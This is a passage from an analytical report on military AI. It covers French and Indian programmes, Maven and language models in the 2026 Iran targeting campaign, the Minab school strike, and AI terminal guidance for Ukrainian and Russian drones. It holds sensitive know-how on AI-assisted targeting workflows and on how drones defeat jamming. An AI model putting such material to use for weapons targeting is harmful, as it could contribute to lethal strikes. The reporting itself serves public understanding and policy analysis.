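Critics can object that sovereignty is no use if it leaves France with second-rate AI. The French plan's €2 billion, spread over several years, is tiny compared with the cost of frontier models. Clapp cites the American Stargate project, announced in 2025 as a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure, more than 200 times the French sum. Clapp also puts military research and development spending by the EU and its members at a combined €14.4 billion a year, and concludes that Europe has a long way to go to match the major powers.

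The French state, however, does not have to bear the full cost of developing frontier models, because Mistral can spread that cost over civilian customers and AMIAD only has to adapt the models. Clapp also notes that China's DeepSeek built a model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Many military tasks, such as drafting contracts or recognising vehicles in images, do not require the most capable model. The objection is stronger for cyber operations, where an opponent with a better model could find flaws that French models miss. And because the ministry relies on Mistral, it would have to accept weaker models or buy foreign ones if the company fell behind.

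If France shares the cost of military AI with other European countries, it also has to share control. Arcadia, a French project for a command system, involves Mistral, the electronics maker Thales and the engine maker Safran. It failed to win EU funding in October 2026, according to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026). The successful projects each brought together about ten companies from several countries, while Arcadia was, for the time being, "too Franco-French". If France keeps Arcadia national, it will have to pay for it alone. France has had similar trouble with a planned European fighter aircraft. The August law refers to the end of work on the joint aircraft and to doubts about the "combat cloud" that was to connect it to other systems.

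Cooperation may be easier on testing. On 12 November 2026 the ministry announced an International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence, due to open in Rennes in summer 2027. The centre will develop common methods for evaluating AI, so that allies can judge how far to trust one another's systems. Unlike AMIAD, it will not build AI for the armed forces. The centre's work could also address the unclear standards for testing and oversight that Grantland and colleagues see as a weakness in French policy.

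France first wanted its international defence AI centre in Rennes to be part of NATO, but the alliance had frozen the creation of such bodies. France went ahead alone and hopes for accreditation later. When it announced the centre, six allied countries had shown interest but none had formally committed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026). The centre is to have at least 34 staff, half of them French. Countries are due to make formal commitments in March 2027.

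### Intelligence and internal security

Much less is public about AI in the French intelligence services. The August law reaffirms their funding, including "special funds" (money set aside for secret operations), so outsiders cannot work out how much goes to AI. It also promises better tools for exploiting satellite data and stronger means of detecting foreign disinformation and tracing it to its source. The gendarmerie polices much of France but belongs to the armed forces, so military AI is hard to separate from police AI. Relying on outside data software is sensitive for an intelligence agency because the software brings together what the agency knows from many sources. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) treats reliance on American technology of this kind as a central question for the French forces' freedom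 of action. The law provides for a French alternative but sets no deadline for it.

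## What has India said and done?

India began planning for military AI at about the same time as France. In February 2018, five months after Putin's remark about ruling the world, the defence ministry set up a task force under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Tata Sons. In March, a junior minister told parliament that AI could have a "transformative impact on security", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The task force reported in June.

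The ministry acted on the report in February 2019 with a four-page order, the Department of Defence Production's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019). The order created a Defence AI Council, which sets overall direction and is supposed to meet twice a year. The defence minister chairs the council, and the heads of the army, navy and air force are members. The order also created a Defence AI Project Agency to set technical standards, rank projects and release money to them as they reach milestones.

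As described in the order, the agency is closer to a committee than to France's AMIAD, which has its own engineers and a supercomputer. Its head is the ministry's secretary for defence production, who also runs a department, and its members represent the armed forces, state laboratories, companies and universities.

Its budget was small too. The ministry promised the agency 1 billion rupees a year for five years and told each of the three services to set aside the same amount from its own budget for AI applications. That makes 4 billion rupees a year, or about $56 million at the 2019 exchange rate. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI in 2024 was about 32 times as much. Public documents do not make clear how much of the money the ministry and the services spent, or what replaced the plan when the five years ended.

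### The 75 products of 2022

On 11 July 2022 Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched 75 AI products at the ministry's first symposium on AI in defence. He quoted Putin's sentence about AI and ruling the world, and said that India had no wish to rule the world but needed AI "so that no country can even think of ruling us". The official press release appears in *Newspapers Clippings* (2022), a daily digest from DRDO, the state's military research organisation. Singh also wanted India to develop autonomous weapons, and one category of the products was called "lethal autonomous weapon systems".

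The launch was part of the celebrations of 75 years of Indian independence, and the ministry may have broadened its definition of defence AI to reach 75 products. The Department of Defence Production (2023) catalogue includes a shipyard's chatbot for personnel questions, a maintenance tool for the Delhi metro and software that warns train drivers of elephants on the line. Many other products are plainly military, such as swarming drones and software for analysing intercepted messages.

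It is hard to find out what became of most of the 75. The ministry published figures for AI projects at state-owned defence companies, which had finished 26 of 61 by March 2022 (Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*). That August, parliament learned that they had finished 40 of 70 (India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*). But a finished project may be only a working prototype. In November 2026 Wing Commander Gaddam Sandeep, who runs an air force innovation office in Bengaluru, said that defence AI still had to move beyond prototypes (Business Standard's *India's armed forces turn to startups to build battlefield tech at speed*, 2026). His remark suggests that many of the 75 never became standard equipment.

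### Two borders and an ocean

The catalogue is more useful as a guide to what India wants AI for. India has disputed mountain borders with Pakistan and China. Pakistan is the weaker rival. The Indian army's daily concern along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, is armed groups slipping across. China is much stronger and, on the estimates Clapp cites, spent 3.5 to 5 times as much on its armed forces in 2024 as India did in 2025. It is also Pakistan's main arms supplier, so India cannot plan for the two separately.

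Soldiers on both borders watch video from cameras and thermal imagers, work that the army calls "monotonous". The army's PRISM software takes in feeds from many cameras, detects movement, identifies what is moving and sounds an alarm. Silent Sentry, a 3D-printed robot, runs along a rail on a border fence and compares the faces of people it detects with a database. Its camera has a range of only 30 metres at night, so covering a long border would take many robots. The army also developed Choukass, a small solar-powered camera that reports by satellite. The army complained that its existing equipment needed a clear line of sight and had to stay on India's side of the border.

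The army's drone software lets a swarm search a large area together, avoid collisions and pick out vehicles and people. When it identifies an enemy, it suggests an action to a human operator. The army's Storm drone, which is for clearing buildings, finds its own way without satellite navigation and can carry a lethal payload. The catalogue has less on defence against drones, which two companies mention only as a possible use of their products. By November 2026 Singh was giving priority to drones, missiles and air defence (Open Magazine's *Drones, Missiles and Air Defence* (2026)). India and Pakistan had fought each other with drones and missiles in May 2025 (section 7).

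There is better evidence of use in maritime surveillance. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, built software that uses ships' positions, courses and speeds to learn how they normally move in each area of sea. It then flags ships that leave the usual route or change speed or course unexpectedly. The company delivered the software to the navy's information analysis centre as part of a larger system. That system replaced software from the American company Raytheon, which made India less dependent on a foreign supplier.

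Intelligence analysts need help with both languages and the volume of material. The army's Intercept Management System sorts intercepted communications from the "Western Theatre", which faces Pakistan, and marks the important ones. Other products in the catalogue translate Mandarin or turn speech into text.

Cheap cameras and alarms help against infiltrators from Pakistan even if each covers only a short stretch of fence, but they would do little to offset China's larger forces. The rivalry with China gives India more reason to invest in tracking ships and translating Mandarin, and to remove Chinese equipment from its own forces. One Indian company advertised its autopilot for use in drones that could replace the Chinese DJI models "currently in use at the Unit level".

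Several products are also for use inside India. Bharat Electronics offers the police and intelligence agencies a tool called ANANT, which maps networks of suspects, analyses the mood of messages by location and predicts where crimes will occur. A private company's iSentinel follows "People of Interest" from camera to camera and is meant partly for areas with left-wing insurgents. Project Seeker is a face-recognition system for guarding bases and for "population monitoring". The army thought the police, paramilitary forces and forest department could also use Storm. Much of this technology is the same as that for border surveillance, but a false match inside the country could lead to the arrest of an innocent citizen. The entries describe what developers offered, not how widely the police have used it.

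### The army's roadmap and the agreement with Sarvam

Dutta (2025) reported in the Financial Express that the army had drawn up a roadmap for using AI by the financial year 2026–27, which ends in March 2027. One of its first priorities was software to help officers absorb information quickly, including chatbots, speech-to-text systems and language models that summarise long reports. The army also planned to combine data from drones, satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, and to use AI for drone swarms, training simulations and information warfare. Dutta relied on unnamed sources, so the article is weaker evidence than the 2019 order, which is public and includes specific sums of money.

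In October 2026, the armed forces' joint headquarters signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, an Indian company that builds language models. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). It gives all three services access to the same models, tools for building AI agents, and systems for analysing maps and images. A separate Sarvam division, Chanakya, will do the work, using infrastructure under Indian control.

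Reports on the Sarvam agreement differ in how much they stress combat. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, knowledge management, training and decision support among the areas of cooperation. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) adds "target acquisition" and combining data from sensor to shooter, with people overseeing operational decisions. The agreement could therefore cover anything from summarising documents to finding targets. As with France's Mistral agreement, it is unclear how much the armed forces will buy.

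Senior officers now discuss AI in terms of combat. In November 2026, Air Marshal Tejinder Singh of the joint headquarters spoke at a military seminar called "AI vs AI", which covered AI-enabled weapons and defences against autonomous systems (Prokerala, *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness*, 2026). The defence minister has been more guarded. Commissioning a warship in July, he said strong conventional forces were as essential as ever and AI would not win wars by itself (Prokerala, *AI may shape future wars, but victory will depend on soldiers*).

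The ministry's purchases fit his view better than they fit the seminar's title. In October it cleared proposals worth 2.12 trillion rupees, covering helicopters, drones, artillery and air defence. That is more than 500 times the yearly sum in the 2019 AI plan, although clearing a proposal is an early step and the spending would be spread over many years. Some of the equipment may contain AI, but India is still mainly buying conventional weapons.

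### Small grants, imported chips and few large models

India spent $92.1 billion on its armed forces in 2025, the fifth-largest total in the world, so it could afford much more military AI than it planned in 2019. Early projects had tiny budgets. One, a network of infrared sensors to detect intruders, received 18 million rupees, less than $300,000 at the time (Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament*). Sums that small can pay for adapting existing software or building a prototype, but not for factories or large computing centres.

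Indian start-ups find it difficult to move from a prototype to mass production. Vipin Yadav, deputy programme director of the ministry's start-up scheme, iDEX, said that having a product ready "doesn't mean we will be able to deliver it in huge numbers". The scheme gives grants and offers a minimum pilot order once a product passes its tests. Commodore S. K. Singh, who runs the navy's technology development cell, warned that grants alone may not pay for a production line.

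The government has tried to solve this by changing its contract terms. Start-ups in iDEX and a related fund can receive up to 15 per cent of a contract's base value in advance, borrow against their intellectual property and get the full cost of raw materials covered. They may also be exempt from contractual damages. These terms apply to companies with contracts worth up to 2.5 billion rupees in total. The changes should help small suppliers that run out of cash while waiting for payment, but they don't require the armed forces to place a second order.

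The Indian navy works with about 150 start-ups. In one case, it asked a company for an AI-powered camera that could see through murky water, then asked the company to add sonar, an echo sounder and a metal detector. The navy put the combined system into service, and the company later adapted the technology for an autonomous underwater vehicle. Such cooperation lets a project grow as users discover what they need, which is harder under a contract with fixed specifications.

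For 2026–27 the army set aside about 85 per cent of its proposed equipment budget for domestic suppliers, according to Capital FM's *Indian Army steps up push for modern technology*. These suppliers' products may still contain foreign chips, so buying from them does not by itself end India's dependence on imports. The first item in the 2022 catalogue, an image-recognition platform that can detect drones, runs on small Nvidia computers, as Russia's V2U drone does. India is not under the sanctions that Russia faces, so it can buy such parts openly, but it would be vulnerable if a supplier's government restricted exports.

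Models are a similar problem. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the government may ask the defence and aerospace sectors to put Indian models first and avoid foreign frontier systems. That would address the same worries about foreign suppliers that France has. But India has few developers of large models, and its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of only 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. One of those developers, Sarvam, agreed in July to work with the American company IBM on "sovereign" AI for government agencies and regulated businesses, as IANS's *IBM partners Sarvam to strengthen India's sovereign AI ecosystem* (2026) reported. India could use Chinese models with published weights, as Russian developers do, but that would be awkward because it has to prepare for war with China.

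Yadav said the armed forces should concentrate on small models for particular tasks, such as surveillance and decision-making, rather than compete on size. This makes sense for a border post or a drone, where power is scarce and the connection to a data centre may fail. The argument is weaker for cyber operations, as it is with France's models, and for analysing huge collections of intelligence.

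### Speaking for the developing world

Indian leaders often present their country as a voice for the "Global South", a common term for developing countries. Their main argument on AI is that a few powers should not control it. Singh called for its "democratic use" in 2022, and India co-sponsored United Nations talks on military AI in June 2026 (section 11). In November 2026 Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh proposed an exchange of ocean data and a maritime AI network for countries around the Indian and Pacific oceans, according to Business Standard's *Defence secy proposes Indo-Pacific ocean data exchange, maritime AI network* (2026). Small coastal states could gain information they cannot afford to collect. India would probably benefit too, because more complete data on shipping would help its navy follow Chinese vessels.

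In a 2022 speech, the defence minister called for both wider access to AI and its use in war. Those aims are compatible, but he also said that people should use AI only for humanity's development and peace, which is harder to reconcile with his call for autonomous weapons. The catalogue also lists developing countries as possible buyers of Storm, including Myanmar, Syria, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which all had armed conflicts at the time. These lists are sales pitches and do not show that India exported anything. India has a good case when it argues for access to chips and models, because it depends on foreign suppliers itself. It is less well placed to speak for the many developing countries that want a ban on autonomous weapons.

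## What has AI done in recent wars?

The United States, Ukraine and Russia have all used AI in combat. American forces have used it mainly at headquarters, to find targets and plan strikes. Ukraine and Russia have put it into cheap drones to steer the last part of the flight. The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest test of AI at headquarters, and Ukraine has the best figures on how much AI improves drones.

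### How Maven helped to choose targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. The Pentagon called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The White House later put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

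The planners used Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it from public demonstrations and unpublished company documents. A strike can go through it as follows:

1. The system puts data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
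2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels.
3. A user selects a target. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and ranks them by distance, fuel and time.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this work and moved information between them by hand.

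Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven when the war began. It lets analysts ask questions in plain English, summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Reports differ on how close it came to choosing targets. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be right if other software produced most of the candidate targets and Claude helped people sort through them.

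People made the final decisions, at least formally. Legal advisers review each target, and a three-star commander usually approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. It is harder to know how much time people had to think about each decision.

### How much faster was it?

Cooper said AI tools could cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, but he did not name the tools. CSIS says the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what was possible before Maven. It also quotes an unnamed official from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who credits image recognition with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

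*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a much smaller increase, to more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The estimates are hard to reconcile, because a tenfold increase implies that American forces could once strike only about 100 targets a day, while a little more than a doubling implies that they struck nearly 500 a day in 2003.

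In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This is the clearest comparison, but it comes from exercises rather than combat, and better networks and ordinary software may explain some of the reduction in staff.

The first day in Iran is also a poor measure of how quickly AI finds new targets. Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning", according to The Washington Times (2026), and the opening salvos hit hundreds of targets that planners had chosen in advance. Over the 38 days, American forces averaged about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Either a long list prepared before the war or a later shortage of worthwhile targets would produce that pattern.

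Some outside experts still give AI much of the credit. Craig Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without it. The Pentagon's figures mostly measure how much AI is used. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported that peak daily use of Maven's language models rose by 4,425 per cent during the campaign, to about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use had produced.

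### Claude, Grok and the capture of Maduro

It is unclear which language model the military used in the strikes on Iran. In June 2026 Stanley said in a sworn statement that the Pentagon relied on a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, within Maven. Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk's Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran* called this the first time a senior American official had explicitly acknowledged that the military used a chatbot in the strikes.

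Stanley also wrote that something had "enabled" American forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Common Dreams took this to mean Grok, while Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, took it to mean Maven as a whole. The government had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was defending the data centre that powers Grok against a lawsuit over its gas turbines. In March it had acknowledged that Claude was still in use for the war. Both models may have helped, but nobody has published what either contributed.

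Even less is known about Claude's part in the raid in which American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing unnamed people, that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on whether any AI model "was used for any specific operation".

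Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises the newspaper's report and mentions AI-enabled targeting for the bombing of several sites in Caracas, but does not explain what Claude contributed. The model could have done anything from summarising documents to analysing targets. When an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude, the question alarmed the Pentagon, according to Scientific American, and worsened the contract dispute (see section 10). Anthropic denies that the question expressed disapproval.

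### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015.

People immediately suspected AI. In March, however, a preliminary military investigation indicated that Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to a New York Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

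Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, based on interviews with former military officials and others. The interviewees thought the base was probably on a list that American analysts had compiled over decades, and that analysts had overlooked the changes in the satellite images. Klare writes that the building had been on an "AI-generated target list", but he too calls AI's role unclear. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot determine what role AI played.

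Later reports put more of the blame on commanders. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that senior officers had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of them said the officers did this for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were in the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder describes another missed chance, when an analyst's note identifying the school got lost between unconnected databases.

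If these accounts are right, people rather than AI mistook a school for a military site, and then overrode the software's warnings. Fast targeting may still have contributed, because commanders who expect to strike 1,000 targets in a day have less time to recheck each one. Central Command also had only one person working on preventing civilian casualties when the war began, as Schwartz notes in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

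American forces made similar mistakes before they had these tools. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". The mission rejected the explanation that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building, as Anzalone (2026) reported in *UN Report*. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, which fits the mission's conclusion. Attacking a school in the belief that it is a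 factory is different from attacking it knowingly, but that belief does not excuse a failure to check what the building is.

Albergotti thinks AI could have prevented the strike, because software that compares old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but someone has to ask for such a check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

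Image recognition also makes mistakes. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer models may do better, but nobody has published comparable figures for Iran.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The increase may have had other causes, such as changes in where and how often American forces attacked.

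### How a drone finishes its attack in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. Jammers fill the radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot may lose control just before the drone reaches its target. Onboard guidance reduces this dependence on radio. The pilot finds a target and locks the software onto it while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target from one camera image to the next and corrects the course until impact, without further commands. Russia's Molniya drone (section 4) works in much the same way.

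The software has to recognise the target before jamming cuts the link, so it helps to recognise targets from further away. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the usual recognition distance in combat grew from 300 metres to about one kilometre, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. It also gives the most widely quoted hit rates. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher hit rate for drones without AI than CSIS does, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The last column below is calculated from the hit rates.

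| Guidance | Share of drones that hit | Average number of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot only, according to CSIS | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Pilot only, according to the Ukrainian official | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous guidance, according to CSIS | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

CSIS describes a three- to fourfold gain, which matches the upper end of its range for pilots. The official's figures give a gain of only about 1.4 to 2.7 times. The difference may come from pilot skill, the amount of jamming or the choice of targets. A fair test would send the same crews against similar targets under the same jamming, with and without the software. The published ranges look more like estimates from people who use or make the drones.

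What counts as a hit also matters. CSIS notes that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact spot. That may be enough against a group of soldiers but not against a tank, which a small charge may damage only if it hits a weak point.

Even so, the guidance software probably helps, because a jammed drone without it usually misses. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who goes by Mex on a 20-kilometre strike against what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." One success is weak evidence of a hit rate, but it shows how the software helps.

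Drones have much more trouble finding targets themselves than following ones a pilot has chosen. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, wrote that Ukraine and Russia were adding limited AI functions to drones as a step toward fully AI-powered ones.

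The technology has spread quickly despite these limits. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 0.5 per cent of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance, and that Bondar estimated its armed forces aimed to raise that share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

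### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles in May 2025, but the use of these weapons doesn't show that either country used AI. A pilot may control a drone by radio, and an air-defence network can track incoming missiles with ordinary software. India's 2022 catalogue of AI products lists what developers were offering at the time, but it doesn't show whether the armed forces used those products in the fighting.

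Both governments had an interest in claiming success, so an official statement that AI helped needs support from wreckage, technical records or an account from the other side. Evidence that a missile was shot down would not show whether AI made any difference. The fighting helps explain why India now gives priority to drones and air defence, but it is weaker evidence of how well India's AI works.

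### Faster strikes, but no victory in Iran

By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

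His criticism points to a wider objection, that faster targeting only moves the bottleneck elsewhere. Software can add a target to a list in seconds, but the missile to hit it takes far longer to build, and American munitions stocks were low after the year's operations (section 2). Someone also has to check the target, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that checking has fallen behind. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities needed to evaluate their models.

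The hardest part is deciding which strikes would help end the war. Maven can rank targets by importance, but only someone with a plan for ending the war can say what purpose striking them would serve. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the war showed the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations over a 90-day period.

Defenders of the technology can reply that speed matters most in the first days of a war, when an attacker can destroy air defences and missiles before the enemy uses them. Caine said that American forces had local air superiority about 57 hours into the campaign. Two people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that its pace had reduced Iran's ability to hit back. But American forces were far stronger than Iran's, so they might have gained air superiority without AI, though more slowly.

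AI could also make it easier to check targets. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, some of the others could verify targets. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. Stanley likewise told a conference that he wants the "best human-machine team possible", according to Breaking Defense. These ideas are a good answer to the worry about checking, provided commanders act on the warnings. They reportedly did not do so before the strike on Minab.

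Maven does not solve the shortage of munitions, because it helps an army use up its missiles faster. Ukraine's experience with onboard guidance is more promising, because the guidance lets an army hit the same number of targets with fewer drones. On the figures above, a Ukrainian unit would save more than a quarter of its drones, and perhaps more than four-fifths. However, Russia has similar guidance, so this saving helps both sides and does not necessarily bring either closer to winning.

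## Why do these governments want it, and are they racing one another?

Ukraine and Russia added guidance software to their drones because jamming made ordinary drones miss. Governments at peace have other reasons to want military AI. Some would apply even if no rival were working on it, such as having more video than their armed forces can watch. Others, above all the fear of falling behind, depend on what rivals are doing or what officials believe rivals are doing.

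### Eight reasons to want military AI

Speed matters because the side that strikes first may destroy a weapon before its owner can use it. Humans may not have time to decide how to respond to incoming missiles, so warships have had automatic defences for decades. A rival's speed adds to the pressure to automate. Robert Work, who set up Project Maven, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made worse decisions but made them faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that armed forces might feel forced to automate even if they were uncomfortable with it. He compared this to stock trading, where algorithms now respond in milliseconds.

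Large numbers of cheap weapons can exhaust an expensive defence. Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, cite the Red Sea, where the US Navy used missiles costing about $2 million against Houthi drones costing about $2,000. Scharre says Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Neither case shows that AI was decisive. AI would mainly help by letting a force fly more drones than it has pilots, since copying a trained model to a thousand more drones costs almost nothing.

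Armed forces also collect far more data than their analysts can examine, so software that sorts it, such as satellite pictures, makes existing sensors more valuable. Old data gains value too, because developers can train models on it. In the Department of War memo of January 2026, Hegseth described the data from two decades of American operations as an advantage "that no other military can replicate".

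AI appeals to countries that cannot recruit more soldiers or do not want to pay for them. Software can take over some staff work and might let one officer control many more machines. Scharre points out that armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies mostly because no commander can give orders to 10,000 people at once. France hopes AI will help it staff new capabilities without raising its personnel target. China's problem seems to be the quality of its officers more than their number.

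Governments also hope that AI will deter attacks, but this is difficult because a weapon deters only those who believe it works. Foreign observers can count tanks and aircraft, but Scharre notes that they cannot easily tell whose swarm software is better without fighting. Armed forces therefore have a reason to show off their AI, and sometimes to exaggerate it, but revealing how it works could help an enemy defeat it.

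National independence is a reason to develop AI at home, since a foreign supplier may cut off access or change its terms. Cai and Zhang class France among the "autonomous developers" for this reason. They class India among the "hedgers", which buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

Industrial growth and military strength can reinforce each other. Military orders can help young companies survive, as the Indian government hopes they will, and a richer economy can pay for stronger forces. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that AI's civilian uses may matter more to national power in the long run than its use in weapons. He compared AI to the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent and China's 6 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied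 or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

Finally, the fear of falling behind can justify buying AI even when its value is uncertain. A country that buys it wastes some money if the technology disappoints, but a country without it could lose a war if it proves decisive. However, the same argument would support buying almost any new weapon.

The table gives a judgement of which reasons weigh most in each country, based on what its government has written, requested or bought.

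| Country | Reasons that seem to weigh most | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Speed, cheap weapons in large numbers, fear of falling behind | Hegseth's memo; the Replicator programme; the 2027 drone request |
| China | Too much data, speed, industrial growth | PLA requests for software that combines sensor data; military journals; national AI plans |
| Russia | Cheap weapons that still work under jamming | Mass-produced drones and recovered wreckage |
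| France | Independence, limited personnel | The Mistral agreement; the August 2026 spending law |
| India | Too much data from borders and seas, independence | The 2022 catalogue; the Sarvam agreement |

The evidence is strongest for Russia, because its forces use these drones in a war. All five governments surely want deterrence, but the table omits it because almost any weapon they buy could serve that purpose.

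### When would two rivals hold back?

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma as a vicious circle, in which people who fear attack gather power and so make others feel less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis showed that this can happen even when no one wants to attack. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy large enough to do that also threatened every other country with a coast.

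Jervis used two simple games to explain when rivals can avoid the trap. Suppose states A and B are each deciding whether to build weapons that fire without human approval. The points here run from 4 for a state's best outcome to 1 for its worst, with A's points listed first. They are illustrative, because Jervis only ranked the outcomes.

The first game is the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

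| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

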